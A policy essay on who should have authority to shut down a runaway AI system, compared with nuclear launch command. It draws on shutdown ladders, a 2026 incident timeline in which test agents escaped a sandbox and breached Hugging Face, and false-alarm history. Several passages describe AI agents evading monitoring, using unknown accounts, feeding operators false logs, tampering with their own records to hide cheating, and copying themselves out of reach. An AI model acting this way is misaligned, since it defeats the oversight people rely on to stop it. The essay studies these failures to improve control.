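The US government owns its nuclear warheads, the missiles that carry them and the network that transmits a launch order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, US doctrine requires nuclear command to be timely, secure and able to survive an attack, and describes the president directing operations "through established command lines". AI companies own their models and often run them on computers owned by others, and no chain of command connects a cabinet secretary to those computers.

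A warhead also has no everyday use, so nobody loses a service when a missile stays in its silo. AI is a general-purpose technology, which is the main reason AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to build AI policy around the nuclear analogy. An order to shut down a model that a criminal is using may also cut off a hospital that uses it.

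The people who receive the order also differ. A missile officer who refuses a lawful order risks prison, whereas a company's engineers can ask its lawyers what the order means, and its executives have money at stake. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build. A company that shuts down a system loses business and helps its competitors.

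This objection has some force, but Anthropic disabled two models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, while publicly disagreeing with it. Large fines would give other companies a reason to comply too. Lawyers can also be useful because a company, unlike a launch officer, can study a shutdown order, obey it and challenge it in court the next day.

Nuclear command policy also requires a human to make the decision. Since its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI instead wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A rule that only a named official may stop a model, copied from the rule that only the president may order a launch, would get in the way of those procedures.

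### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, gives the most detailed account of how a shutdown could fail. It arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control system in six escalating steps, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most damaging.

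| Step | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
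| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centers | One missed connection keeps the system online, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches computers abroad |

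Agents have shown signs in tests of being able to get around monitoring, and have acquired and used accounts that their operators did not know about. Backup power is also an obstacle, since data centers in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. If the companies refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order.

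They illustrate the problem with a case well short of a global catastrophe. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. The developer has no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

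The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here. Its duties cover only copies that a company controls. The developer does not control this copy, and the mid-sized firm that does would probably fall below the bill's revenue threshold. A homeland security secretary who was certain that the agent was dangerous might have nobody to send an order to, even if many colleagues had agreed to it.

#### Every path or any path

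Any two of the five crews in a missile squadron can launch all its missiles, so a launch order can succeed even if three crews fail to act. To isolate a data center from the internet, however, officials must reach the owner of every connection, and a single unresponsive owner could leave it online. If each crew and each network company independently had a 95 percent chance of acting in time, at least two of the five crews would act more than 99.99 percent of the time. Ten network companies would all act only about 60 percent of the time.

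Arguments from either side of the nuclear debate transfer poorly to an AI shutdown. Defenders of sole authority want to prevent anyone at the top from vetoing an order, but that would not ensure that the ten companies carrying out a shutdown comply. Reformers want to add a veto because subordinates can do so little to stop a presidential launch order. In a shutdown, many people can already stop the order from working, some simply by not responding to it.

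Officials could partly compensate by trying several steps of the ladder at once, since one success might be enough. But the steps may not fail independently. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or falsify the evidence so that nobody thinks one is needed. Nuclear command does not face this problem, because missiles cannot influence the people who control them.

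#### Copies out of reach

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped copy could run at many more sites than could have trained it. Those sites are smaller and harder to detect, and some will be in countries where a US order has no force. The British government faced the same limit on its jurisdiction in September 2026, when it rejected calls for a kill switch. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reports the objection that a British switch would do nothing about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

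In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. If an agent can copy itself to new machines faster than anyone can find it, it hardly matters which official signs the shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues accept this limit and confine their analysis to agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere.

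#### Who decides and who carries it out

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. This criticism is a little unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which does deal with how a company would stop its own model. It seems right about the steps that involve data centers, internet carriers and utilities.

### Shutdown at different layers

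A president's launch order fits in a message of about 150 characters because planners worked out the targets and timing long before. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why an AI shutdown order is harder to write. Officials could intervene in the chips and buildings, in the networks, or in the software that lets a model act. At each level, an "intervention owner", which may not be the company that built the model, has technical control.

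The possible actions at a single level also vary widely. On a network, an operator could block one internet address or disconnect many. In a data center, the operator could cut power to one chip or to the whole building. Broader actions are likely to disrupt more people who have nothing to do with the incident.

The right action depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only need to close an account or block an address. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may call for several broader actions by different owners. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials may have to answer four questions before issuing an order:

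- Where is the incident coming from?
- What is the least disruptive action that would stop it?
- Who controls that action, and how can officials contact them?
- How will anyone check that it worked?

Someone could prepare many of these answers in advance. STRATCOM already prepares nuclear strike options for the president's black book, and an AI equivalent would list data centers, network operators and night-shift phone numbers for both. This planning may be a more useful model than sole authority, and it would help whether one official or three had to approve the order.

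The phrase "kill switch" understates the work a shutdown can require. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. He thinks local action would have been enough for the incidents so far, which is a fair reason not to treat the hardest cases as typical. For example, DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face was a pre-release system called GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore did not have to consider the effect on ordinary customers before stopping it.

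### The switch as a target

Some critics think no official should hold an AI kill switch, alone or with others. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would not fix the problem its supporters worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It favors rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead. The article opens with an imagined AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. A shutdown command that depended on those passwords would fail in the emergency it was meant for.

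The danger grows with the number of machines a switch can reach. In 2024, researchers from universities and industry, including OpenAI, proposed controlling AI through its chips, as HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reported. Under one version, summarized on Slashdot, a regulator would periodically renew each chip's digital license, and chips with expired licenses would slow down or stop. The researchers warned that criminals might attack such a switch if engineers implemented it badly.

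Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at Berkeley, described a stricter design to Hall. Each data center chip would need a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. Feaver's always/never dilemma for nuclear weapons also applies to this design. The chips would stop even if the authorities' systems were down, which satisfies "always". But an attacker could shut down every chip by blocking the message, which badly violates "never".

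A hijacked kill switch could do a great deal of harm because so many organizations now rely on the same few models. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that using a kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organizations to plan for it. An attacker could cause that disruption by hacking the shutdown system or impersonating the official in charge of it, without having to break into thousands of companies.

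Rosenfeld's *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (2026) would give neither government nor industry control of the shutdown. In an emergency, mechanical breakers with no internet connection would automatically cut power to the internet, and so to AI. This leaves no official for an attacker to impersonate, but someone would still have to define an emergency in advance, and the breakers would cut off far more than AI.

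The vulnerability argument is strong against a single remote control for every chip. It is much weaker against the Kill Switch Act, because the bill would leave the controls with the companies and an impostor would have to fool their staff. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants have long used emergency shutdown systems. A shutdown mechanism is therefore not reckless in itself.

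Supporters can also point to actual incidents. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies after a vendor mistakenly gave them internet access. These cases strengthen the argument for being able to stop a model, but Anthropic found them only by looking back through its records, and a switch would not have helped until someone noticed the problem.

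### What can survive the criticism

The nuclear debate can still be useful for deciding who should have authority. In 1948, the United States settled who could order a nuclear strike, decades before it finished fitting its weapons with coded controls. Congress could similarly choose an official for AI emergencies while engineers and lawyers are still working out how to reach a distant data center.

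The Brown paper itself gives a reason to do so. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the earlier steps of their ladder could fail, and one is that nobody can agree quickly enough that a system is out of control. Better wiring would not solve that problem, but the arguments about lone decision-makers, missing officials and second signatures are all relevant to it, even though officials would be trying to stop a machine rather than start a war.

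The comparison with nuclear command is least reliable when it leads people to assume that an order will work. Nuclear planners earned that confidence over decades by building a chain of command for one purpose. A secretary who signed an AI shutdown order would rely on strangers in several companies, some of whom might be hearing from the government for the first time. If the AI system could imitate the secretary's voice, those strangers would need a way to verify the order and any later call cancelling it.

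## How quickly an AI emergency must be declared

Defenders of sole authority say there may be no time to ask a second person. For AI, that argument works only if an emergency moves about as fast as a missile attack and waiting for officials to agree causes a large part of the delay. Two AI cases from the summer of 2026 have enough recorded dates and times to check both conditions.

### Where the nuclear minutes go

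By common estimates, a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less. If a president wants to launch before the attack lands, detecting the attack, deciding how to respond and launching must all happen within that time.

By Knight-Boyle's timings, radar confirms an attack about ten minutes into the incoming missiles' flight, and sending the order and launching land-based missiles takes about three minutes. That leaves the president less than ten minutes to hear the options and choose. Ronald Reagan put the time at six minutes and asked how anyone could "apply reason at a time like that".

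If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, about 17 minutes remain after allowing ten for the president's decision and three for the launch. In that time, officers have to assess the warning, find the president and connect the advisers, and the US missiles have to clear their silos. If the missile takes 15 minutes, two minutes remain, and the president might have to decide before any radar has confirmed the attack.

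Correcting a false alarm can take longer than Reagan's decision window. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming missile. The agency took 18 minutes to correct it by email and 38 minutes by text message, three to six times as long as Reagan's window. The military had detected no missile, but Knight-Boyle asks how people would have interpreted the silence if it had come during a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary.

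The deadline for a nuclear launch decision comes from the option to launch under attack. Land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so a president who waits may lose them, which creates pressure to launch them before they are destroyed. A president willing to rely on submarine-launched missiles can wait, and one who raises the possibility of a launch when no attack is under way has no deadline. Even in the nuclear case, the need for speed justifies a single decision-maker only for a launch under attack.

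### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents attacking an outside company on their own. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity during a test. On-call staff let the test continue |
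| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline. Cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents in the tests reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
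| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and its relatives in stages |

The attack was quick. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes the company's own reconstruction, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July (the evening of 8 July in California) to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that they went from a first foothold to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Sources told Bloomberg that a human hacker would have needed weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

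Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in by itself, while OpenAI was still unaware of its agents' role, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection only to "earlier this week", a week that began on Monday 13 July. The break-in had started on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

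Hugging Face had reported the breach to law enforcement by 16 July, but could not say whose agents were responsible. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration shortly before going public on 21 July, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). By 23 July the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also been briefed, according to a White House official in Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

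An official with the power to order a shutdown would therefore not have known which company to call until 20 July, 12 days after the agents reached the internet. A second official who took half an hour to agree would have added about 0.2 percent to the delay.

### The Commerce order, hour by hour

The Commerce Department acted much faster against Anthropic. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Amazon's Andy Jassy had taken his concerns to senior officials only on Thursday, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Several calls with Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed, and White House officials said they spent hours asking the company to work with them. Fable 5 was unavailable within hours of the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks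 Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

Anthropic's senior technical staff, the people best able to explain the jailbreak, flew to Washington that weekend and met officials in person only after the decision had been made and both models were off. Officials may have had a reason to hurry, because Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the jailbreak, though it was unclear on what evidence. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. A second official could have asked about that evidence on Friday afternoon without delaying the order for long.

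### Four intervals

An emergency response has four stages: noticing that something is wrong, working out what is happening and which system is responsible, having someone with authority decide what to order, and carrying out the order until the system has stopped. A concurrence requirement mainly lengthens the decision stage.

| Interval | Missile attack | Hugging Face breach, at OpenAI | Commerce order |
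|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Almost instant | First alert 11 days before the agents reached the internet on 8 July | At most about two days after release |
| Understanding | Minutes | 23 days from that alert | Unclear |
| Deciding | Less than 10 minutes | Hours | Roughly a day |
| Carrying out | 3 minutes for land-based missiles, 16 for submarines | Hours for the first steps, nine days for the last | Hours |

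Understanding the incident took OpenAI far longer than any other step. Staff noticed the June activity, traced it to a cybersecurity test and judged that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. After the July alert, the company repaired the damage within two days and restarted its tests, but the leaders of incident response did not yet understand how the agents were working together. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

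OpenAI had the relevant facts for weeks, but nobody put them together. The company admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". California alleges in a lawsuit filed in November that the company ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The signs may look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for employees to follow everything, according to people quoted by Reuters in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

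The shutdown also took longer to carry out than to decide on. OpenAI stopped the test and cut off the agents' network access quickly, but it was still finding and shutting down a related version of the model on 29 July. The company has not said when it decided to shut down each version, so some of those nine days may have been spent on further decisions.

With the Commerce order, by contrast, deciding took up most of the known time, and it is unclear how much the department understood beforehand. An extra evening with Anthropic's engineers would have helped the department more than waiting for a signature would have hurt it.

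#### Getting the news to an official

A federal official cannot start to understand an incident until someone reports it. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The AI Kill Switch Act would also give companies 15 days to report an incident. If that period had started on 20 July, it would have ended on 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last version of the model.

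Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that where a full report would interfere with the response, a company could send a simple notice first and the details later. They also think that many incidents, including ones like this breach, could have relaxed deadlines. A relaxed deadline seems right for the full report but not for the notice. A three-line notice on 5 July, saying that AI agents had taken over an internal service, would have given a government engineer a reason to call before the agents reached the internet.

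The White House's framework for advanced models has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that happen before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Preparation can also shorten the time needed to understand an incident. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which would usually take days. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The team then switched to a Chinese open model on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to test such a model before they need it, and a government office that might have to make an emergency finding should do the same.

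### What half an hour costs

If a second official took 30 minutes to agree, the delay would be five times Reagan's six-minute window and about the whole flight time of a land-based missile, but only 0.7 percent of the roughly 72 hours between the release of Fable 5 and Lutnick's letter. That percentage understates the delay, because officials were unaware of any problem for much of that time. The letter came between 17 and 41 hours after Jassy's warning, depending on when he called on Thursday, and 30 minutes is 1 to 3 percent of that period.

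These percentages are a poor measure of the harm done during a delay. If the harm doubles every *T* hours, a delay of *d* hours multiplies it by 2^(*d*/*T*). For three doubling times, the table shows how much a 30-minute delay increases the harm and the longest delay that increases it by no more than 10 percent.

| Harm doubles every | Effect of a 30-minute wait | Longest wait that adds at most 10 percent |
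|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.5 percent more harm | 3.3 hours |
| 1 hour | 41 percent more harm | 8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 64 times as much harm | 41 seconds |

Under this formula, a half-hour delay increases the harm by the same proportion at any stage of the response. If harm doubles every hour, noticing the problem 12 hours sooner reduces the harm by a factor of about 4,000, while removing a 30-minute wait for a signature reduces it by 29 percent. A government that wants to act faster should therefore work first on detection and reporting, where it can save more hours.

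A defender of a single decision-maker can reply that the most harm is added in the last half-hour. After 12 doublings, another 41 percent is an enormous amount, and officials who found out late have even more reason not to wait. This is a good argument, and better monitoring in future won't help an official facing an emergency that has already grown. But the argument applies equally to a half-hour spent looking for the right engineer at a data center, and officials could remove that delay and still get a second opinion.

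The formula is also only a rough guide. Nobody has published a doubling time for a real AI incident, and the 13 hours at Hugging Face are the time it took to gain control in one case, not a rate of growth. Growth also stops when an agent runs out of machines it can break into. Some harm happens all at once, as when an agent copies a company's secrets, and an order that arrives even a minute later is too late to prevent it.

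### When no official is fast enough

If harm doubles every five minutes, even a single official is too slow. A secretary who decided in six minutes would let the harm more than double. If it took 20 minutes to wake the secretary and explain the problem, the harm would be 16 times as great before the secretary decided anything. The response has to come instead from an automatic limit, or from company staff who already have permission to act.

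A pre-agreed trigger is a condition a company sets in advance, together with the action that follows when it is met. For example, if an agent reaches the internet during a training run or test that forbids it, the run stops until a named manager restarts it. Such a rule could have interrupted work at OpenAI as early as May, when a team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Staff would then have had to argue for restarting a run rather than for interrupting one.

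OpenAI has some evidence that software could activate such a trigger. After the breach, it ran its automatic review system, which checks agents' actions in its commercial products, on records of the incident. The system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI had not been using it in those tests. The result is encouraging but limited, because the company chose the records after it knew what had happened and did not say how often the system flags harmless work. Flagging a dangerous action is also not enough if nothing then stops it, as in June, when the alert worked as intended but the test continued.

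A trigger must also rely on records that the model cannot alter. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating. An automatic limit based only on those logs would fail when a model was hiding something. Records from network equipment outside the test environment would be a better source.

Tests are a good place to start using automatic stops, because stopping a test interrupts no customers and the danger is greater there. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the systems around it during these tests can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and controls used for ChatGPT. For a model that hospitals rely on, an automatic action should be narrower than a shutdown, such as blocking new connections or preventing the model from starting more copies while people investigate.

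House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) raised the same weakness in a 31 July letter to OpenAI, complaining that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". No federal order could have met that standard. The Kill Switch Act would do little to fix the problem, because its definition of an incident excludes structured testing, which would leave companies largely to set their own triggers for tests. Congress could instead require each company to file its triggers in advance and report every time one goes off.

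### The middle band

When harm takes a day or more to double, waiting for a second person to concur makes almost no difference. The case Colgan and colleagues imagine, in which an agent breaks into hundreds of organizations over several weeks, is this slow. The difficult cases have doubling times from perhaps half an hour to several hours. A single official could still act in time, but the delay from a careless concurrence rule could remove much of the advantage of acting quickly.

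Most of the waiting can be avoided if the duty officer calls both officials at once, so that they can read the evidence at the same time. Suppose each official takes ten minutes on average to answer, and the chance of an answer in any given minute stays the same however long the wait has lasted. Calling them one after the other would take 20 minutes on average, and calling them together would take 15. The second official would therefore add about five minutes to the ten needed to reach one. If harm doubles every hour, a five-minute wait increases it by 6 percent, compared with 41 percent for a half-hour wait.

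A company can also give the officials more time to confer by cutting a system's internet access. If this works, the harm stops growing or grows much more slowly, and the officials can take an hour to decide whether to order a full shutdown. If the company refuses or its controls fail, the officials learn something important about the incident.

Pre-agreed triggers would help officials too. Colgan and colleagues take their definition of loss of control from a 2025 RAND report on preparing for such emergencies. It covers situations in which human oversight fails to "adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Two sensible people could argue for hours about whether a case fits this definition, but they could agree much faster on whether a company had confirmed that copies of its model were running on computers outside the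 company's control. The definition is useful for planning, but officials would need to turn it into a short list of such events before an emergency, so that the second official would only have to check a fact by phone.

Forecasts of a "fast takeoff", in which AI systems would help build better AI systems and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or months, make this preparation more urgent. Harm might spread more slowly than ability grows, since a very capable model might still be running on computers that its developer can switch off. But a rule that suited one generation of models could be too slow for the next. If the doubling time fell from two hours to one, a 30-minute wait would increase the harm by 41 percent instead of 19 percent. Congress should therefore let officials shorten the time limits without a new law.

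In a fast enough takeoff, every serious emergency would develop too quickly for officials to respond, even if one person had the power to act at once. This is less an argument for giving one person that power than for making the important decisions before a new model starts running, when two officials could spend a week on the evidence.

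## What a wrong decision costs and how many people should have to agree

Requiring a second person to agree takes time. It also makes officials less likely to act on an emergency that does not exist (a false alarm) and more likely to fail to act on a real one (a miss). Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does, and in an AI emergency the harms may be nearly the reverse of those in a nuclear one.

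### What can be undone

Nobody can recall a missile, so a president who launches on a false warning starts a nuclear war. Waiting during a real attack is less harmful than it sounds. The country would suffer terribly, but launching would not stop the warheads already in flight, and US submarines could still retaliate.

An official can usually reverse a mistaken AI shutdown, but the shutdown still does some harm. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order gives a rough idea of how much, although the two sides still disagree about whether the order was a mistake. Fable 5 was off for about 19 days. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but they could still use the company's other models. Anthropic has since told investors that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions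 could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Nobody seems to have published a dollar figure for the outage. The AI Kill Switch Act would start to apply to a model at $500 million in annual revenue. By a crude estimate, if every customer of a model earning that much stopped paying for 19 days, the company would lose about $26 million, roughly a quarter of the $100 million in economic damage that the bill counts as an incident.

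The order harmed users in addition to reducing revenue. Elly Rostoum, a senior fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that it hurt the people who defend computer systems, because they constantly use such models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic showed the research behind the order to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". Rostoum adds that allied governments learned they could lose American AI without warning, and that switching the model back on does not restore their trust. A badly written order can also hinder repairs. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees from a model may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it.

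In an AI emergency, a miss may be the mistake that nobody can undo. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of how likely such a disaster is. But a miss could become permanent if a model copied itself to computers that no order could reach. Most misses will be much less serious. For example, OpenAI overlooked signs of its agents' behavior for weeks in the summer of 2026 and was still able to shut the models down.

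### Nuclear warnings that were wrong

The nuclear record shows how often false warnings arise and what has kept them from ending in a launch. The satellites that watch for missiles must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also detect other sources of heat. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted 3,703 routine conferences about warning data between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. They convened a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, only four times, and they never convened a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

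#### November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning system, and screens at US command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The same picture appeared in several places at once, so it did not look like a local glitch (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*).

NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers noticed inconsistencies within 60 seconds and judged the warning false in less than six minutes, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard.

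Brown may have made the episode sound more orderly than it was. He told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. NORAD also concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", according to a National Security Archive headline.

#### June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD said it had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent crews to their bombers to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine launches.

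Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the reported launches followed no logical pattern, and the posts were seeing different numbers. Investigators blamed a computer chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same way to find the fault. The false warning came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

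One of these alarms came close to reaching the president. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone in the middle of the night that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was convinced the United States had to strike back. A minute before he meant to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former defense secretary. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began in the middle of the night.

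#### September 1983 and January 1995

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had about ten minutes to judge whether they were real, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). A study of near misses by the think tank Chatham House reports that readings from other satellites in the network matched the warning and that the computer gave it the highest reliability rating.

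Petrov still had doubts because Soviet radar had found nothing, he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and the rating seemed too high for the conditions. He later put the odds at "50/50", but he reported a false alarm and waited to find out whether he was right. Investigators eventually found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Petrov was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer, and he was on duty that night only because a colleague was sick.

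On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American Trident missile. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Most accounts in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) agree that officers recognized the mistake within minutes, though a Russian newspaper later put it at about half an hour. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rates the danger at 3 out of 10. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and thinks aides may have staged the briefcase scene the next day.

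#### How close they came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. But GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgments can be right, because a false alarm can do harm even if nobody fires. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

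### The arithmetic of a second signature

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) developed a theory of how an organization's structure affects its mistakes when people sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so fewer bad projects get through but more good ones are rejected. In what they call a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve a project, which has the opposite effect. They were writing about economic decisions, but the same logic applies to emergency orders.

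Suppose two officials judge each suspected emergency independently. Each has a probability *a* of mistaking a false alarm for a real emergency and a probability *b* of missing a real one. If both must agree to act, they act on a false alarm only when both are fooled, so the probability is *a*². They fail to act on a real emergency if either official misses it, so the probability is 2*b* − *b*². If either can act alone, the probability of acting on a false alarm is 2*a* − *a*² and the probability of missing a real emergency is *b*².

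For illustration, suppose *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.10, and one suspected emergency in ten is real. The expected loss is the sum of each mistake's probability times the loss it causes. If a false alarm causes a loss of 100 and a miss causes a loss of 10, a lone official's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.10 × 10 = 4.6 per suspected emergency. The table gives the results for four rules under two sets of losses. The first set resembles a nuclear launch, where the false alarm is worse, and the second resembles a severe AI emergency, where the miss is worse.

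| Rule | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Loss if a false alarm costs 100 and a miss 10 | Loss if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 5% | 10% | 4.6 | 1.045 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.25% | 19% | 0.415 | 1.902 |
| Either of two may act | 9.75% | 1% | 8.785 | 0.188 |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.725% | 2.8% | 0.681 | 0.287 |

Requiring both officials to agree is the best rule if acting wrongly does more harm than wrongly failing to act, as assumed for a nuclear launch. It is the worst rule if failing to act does more harm, as assumed for an AI shutdown. A reformer who wants a second signature on a launch order can therefore consistently oppose one on an AI shutdown.

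If two officials are equally good and judge independently, a lone decision-maker's loss falls exactly halfway between the loss when both must agree and the loss when either can act alone. This holds for any error rates and any amount of harm from each kind of error. One person deciding alone is therefore never the best of the three rules, unless all three tie. The case for a lone decision-maker has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as the time it takes to reach a second official.

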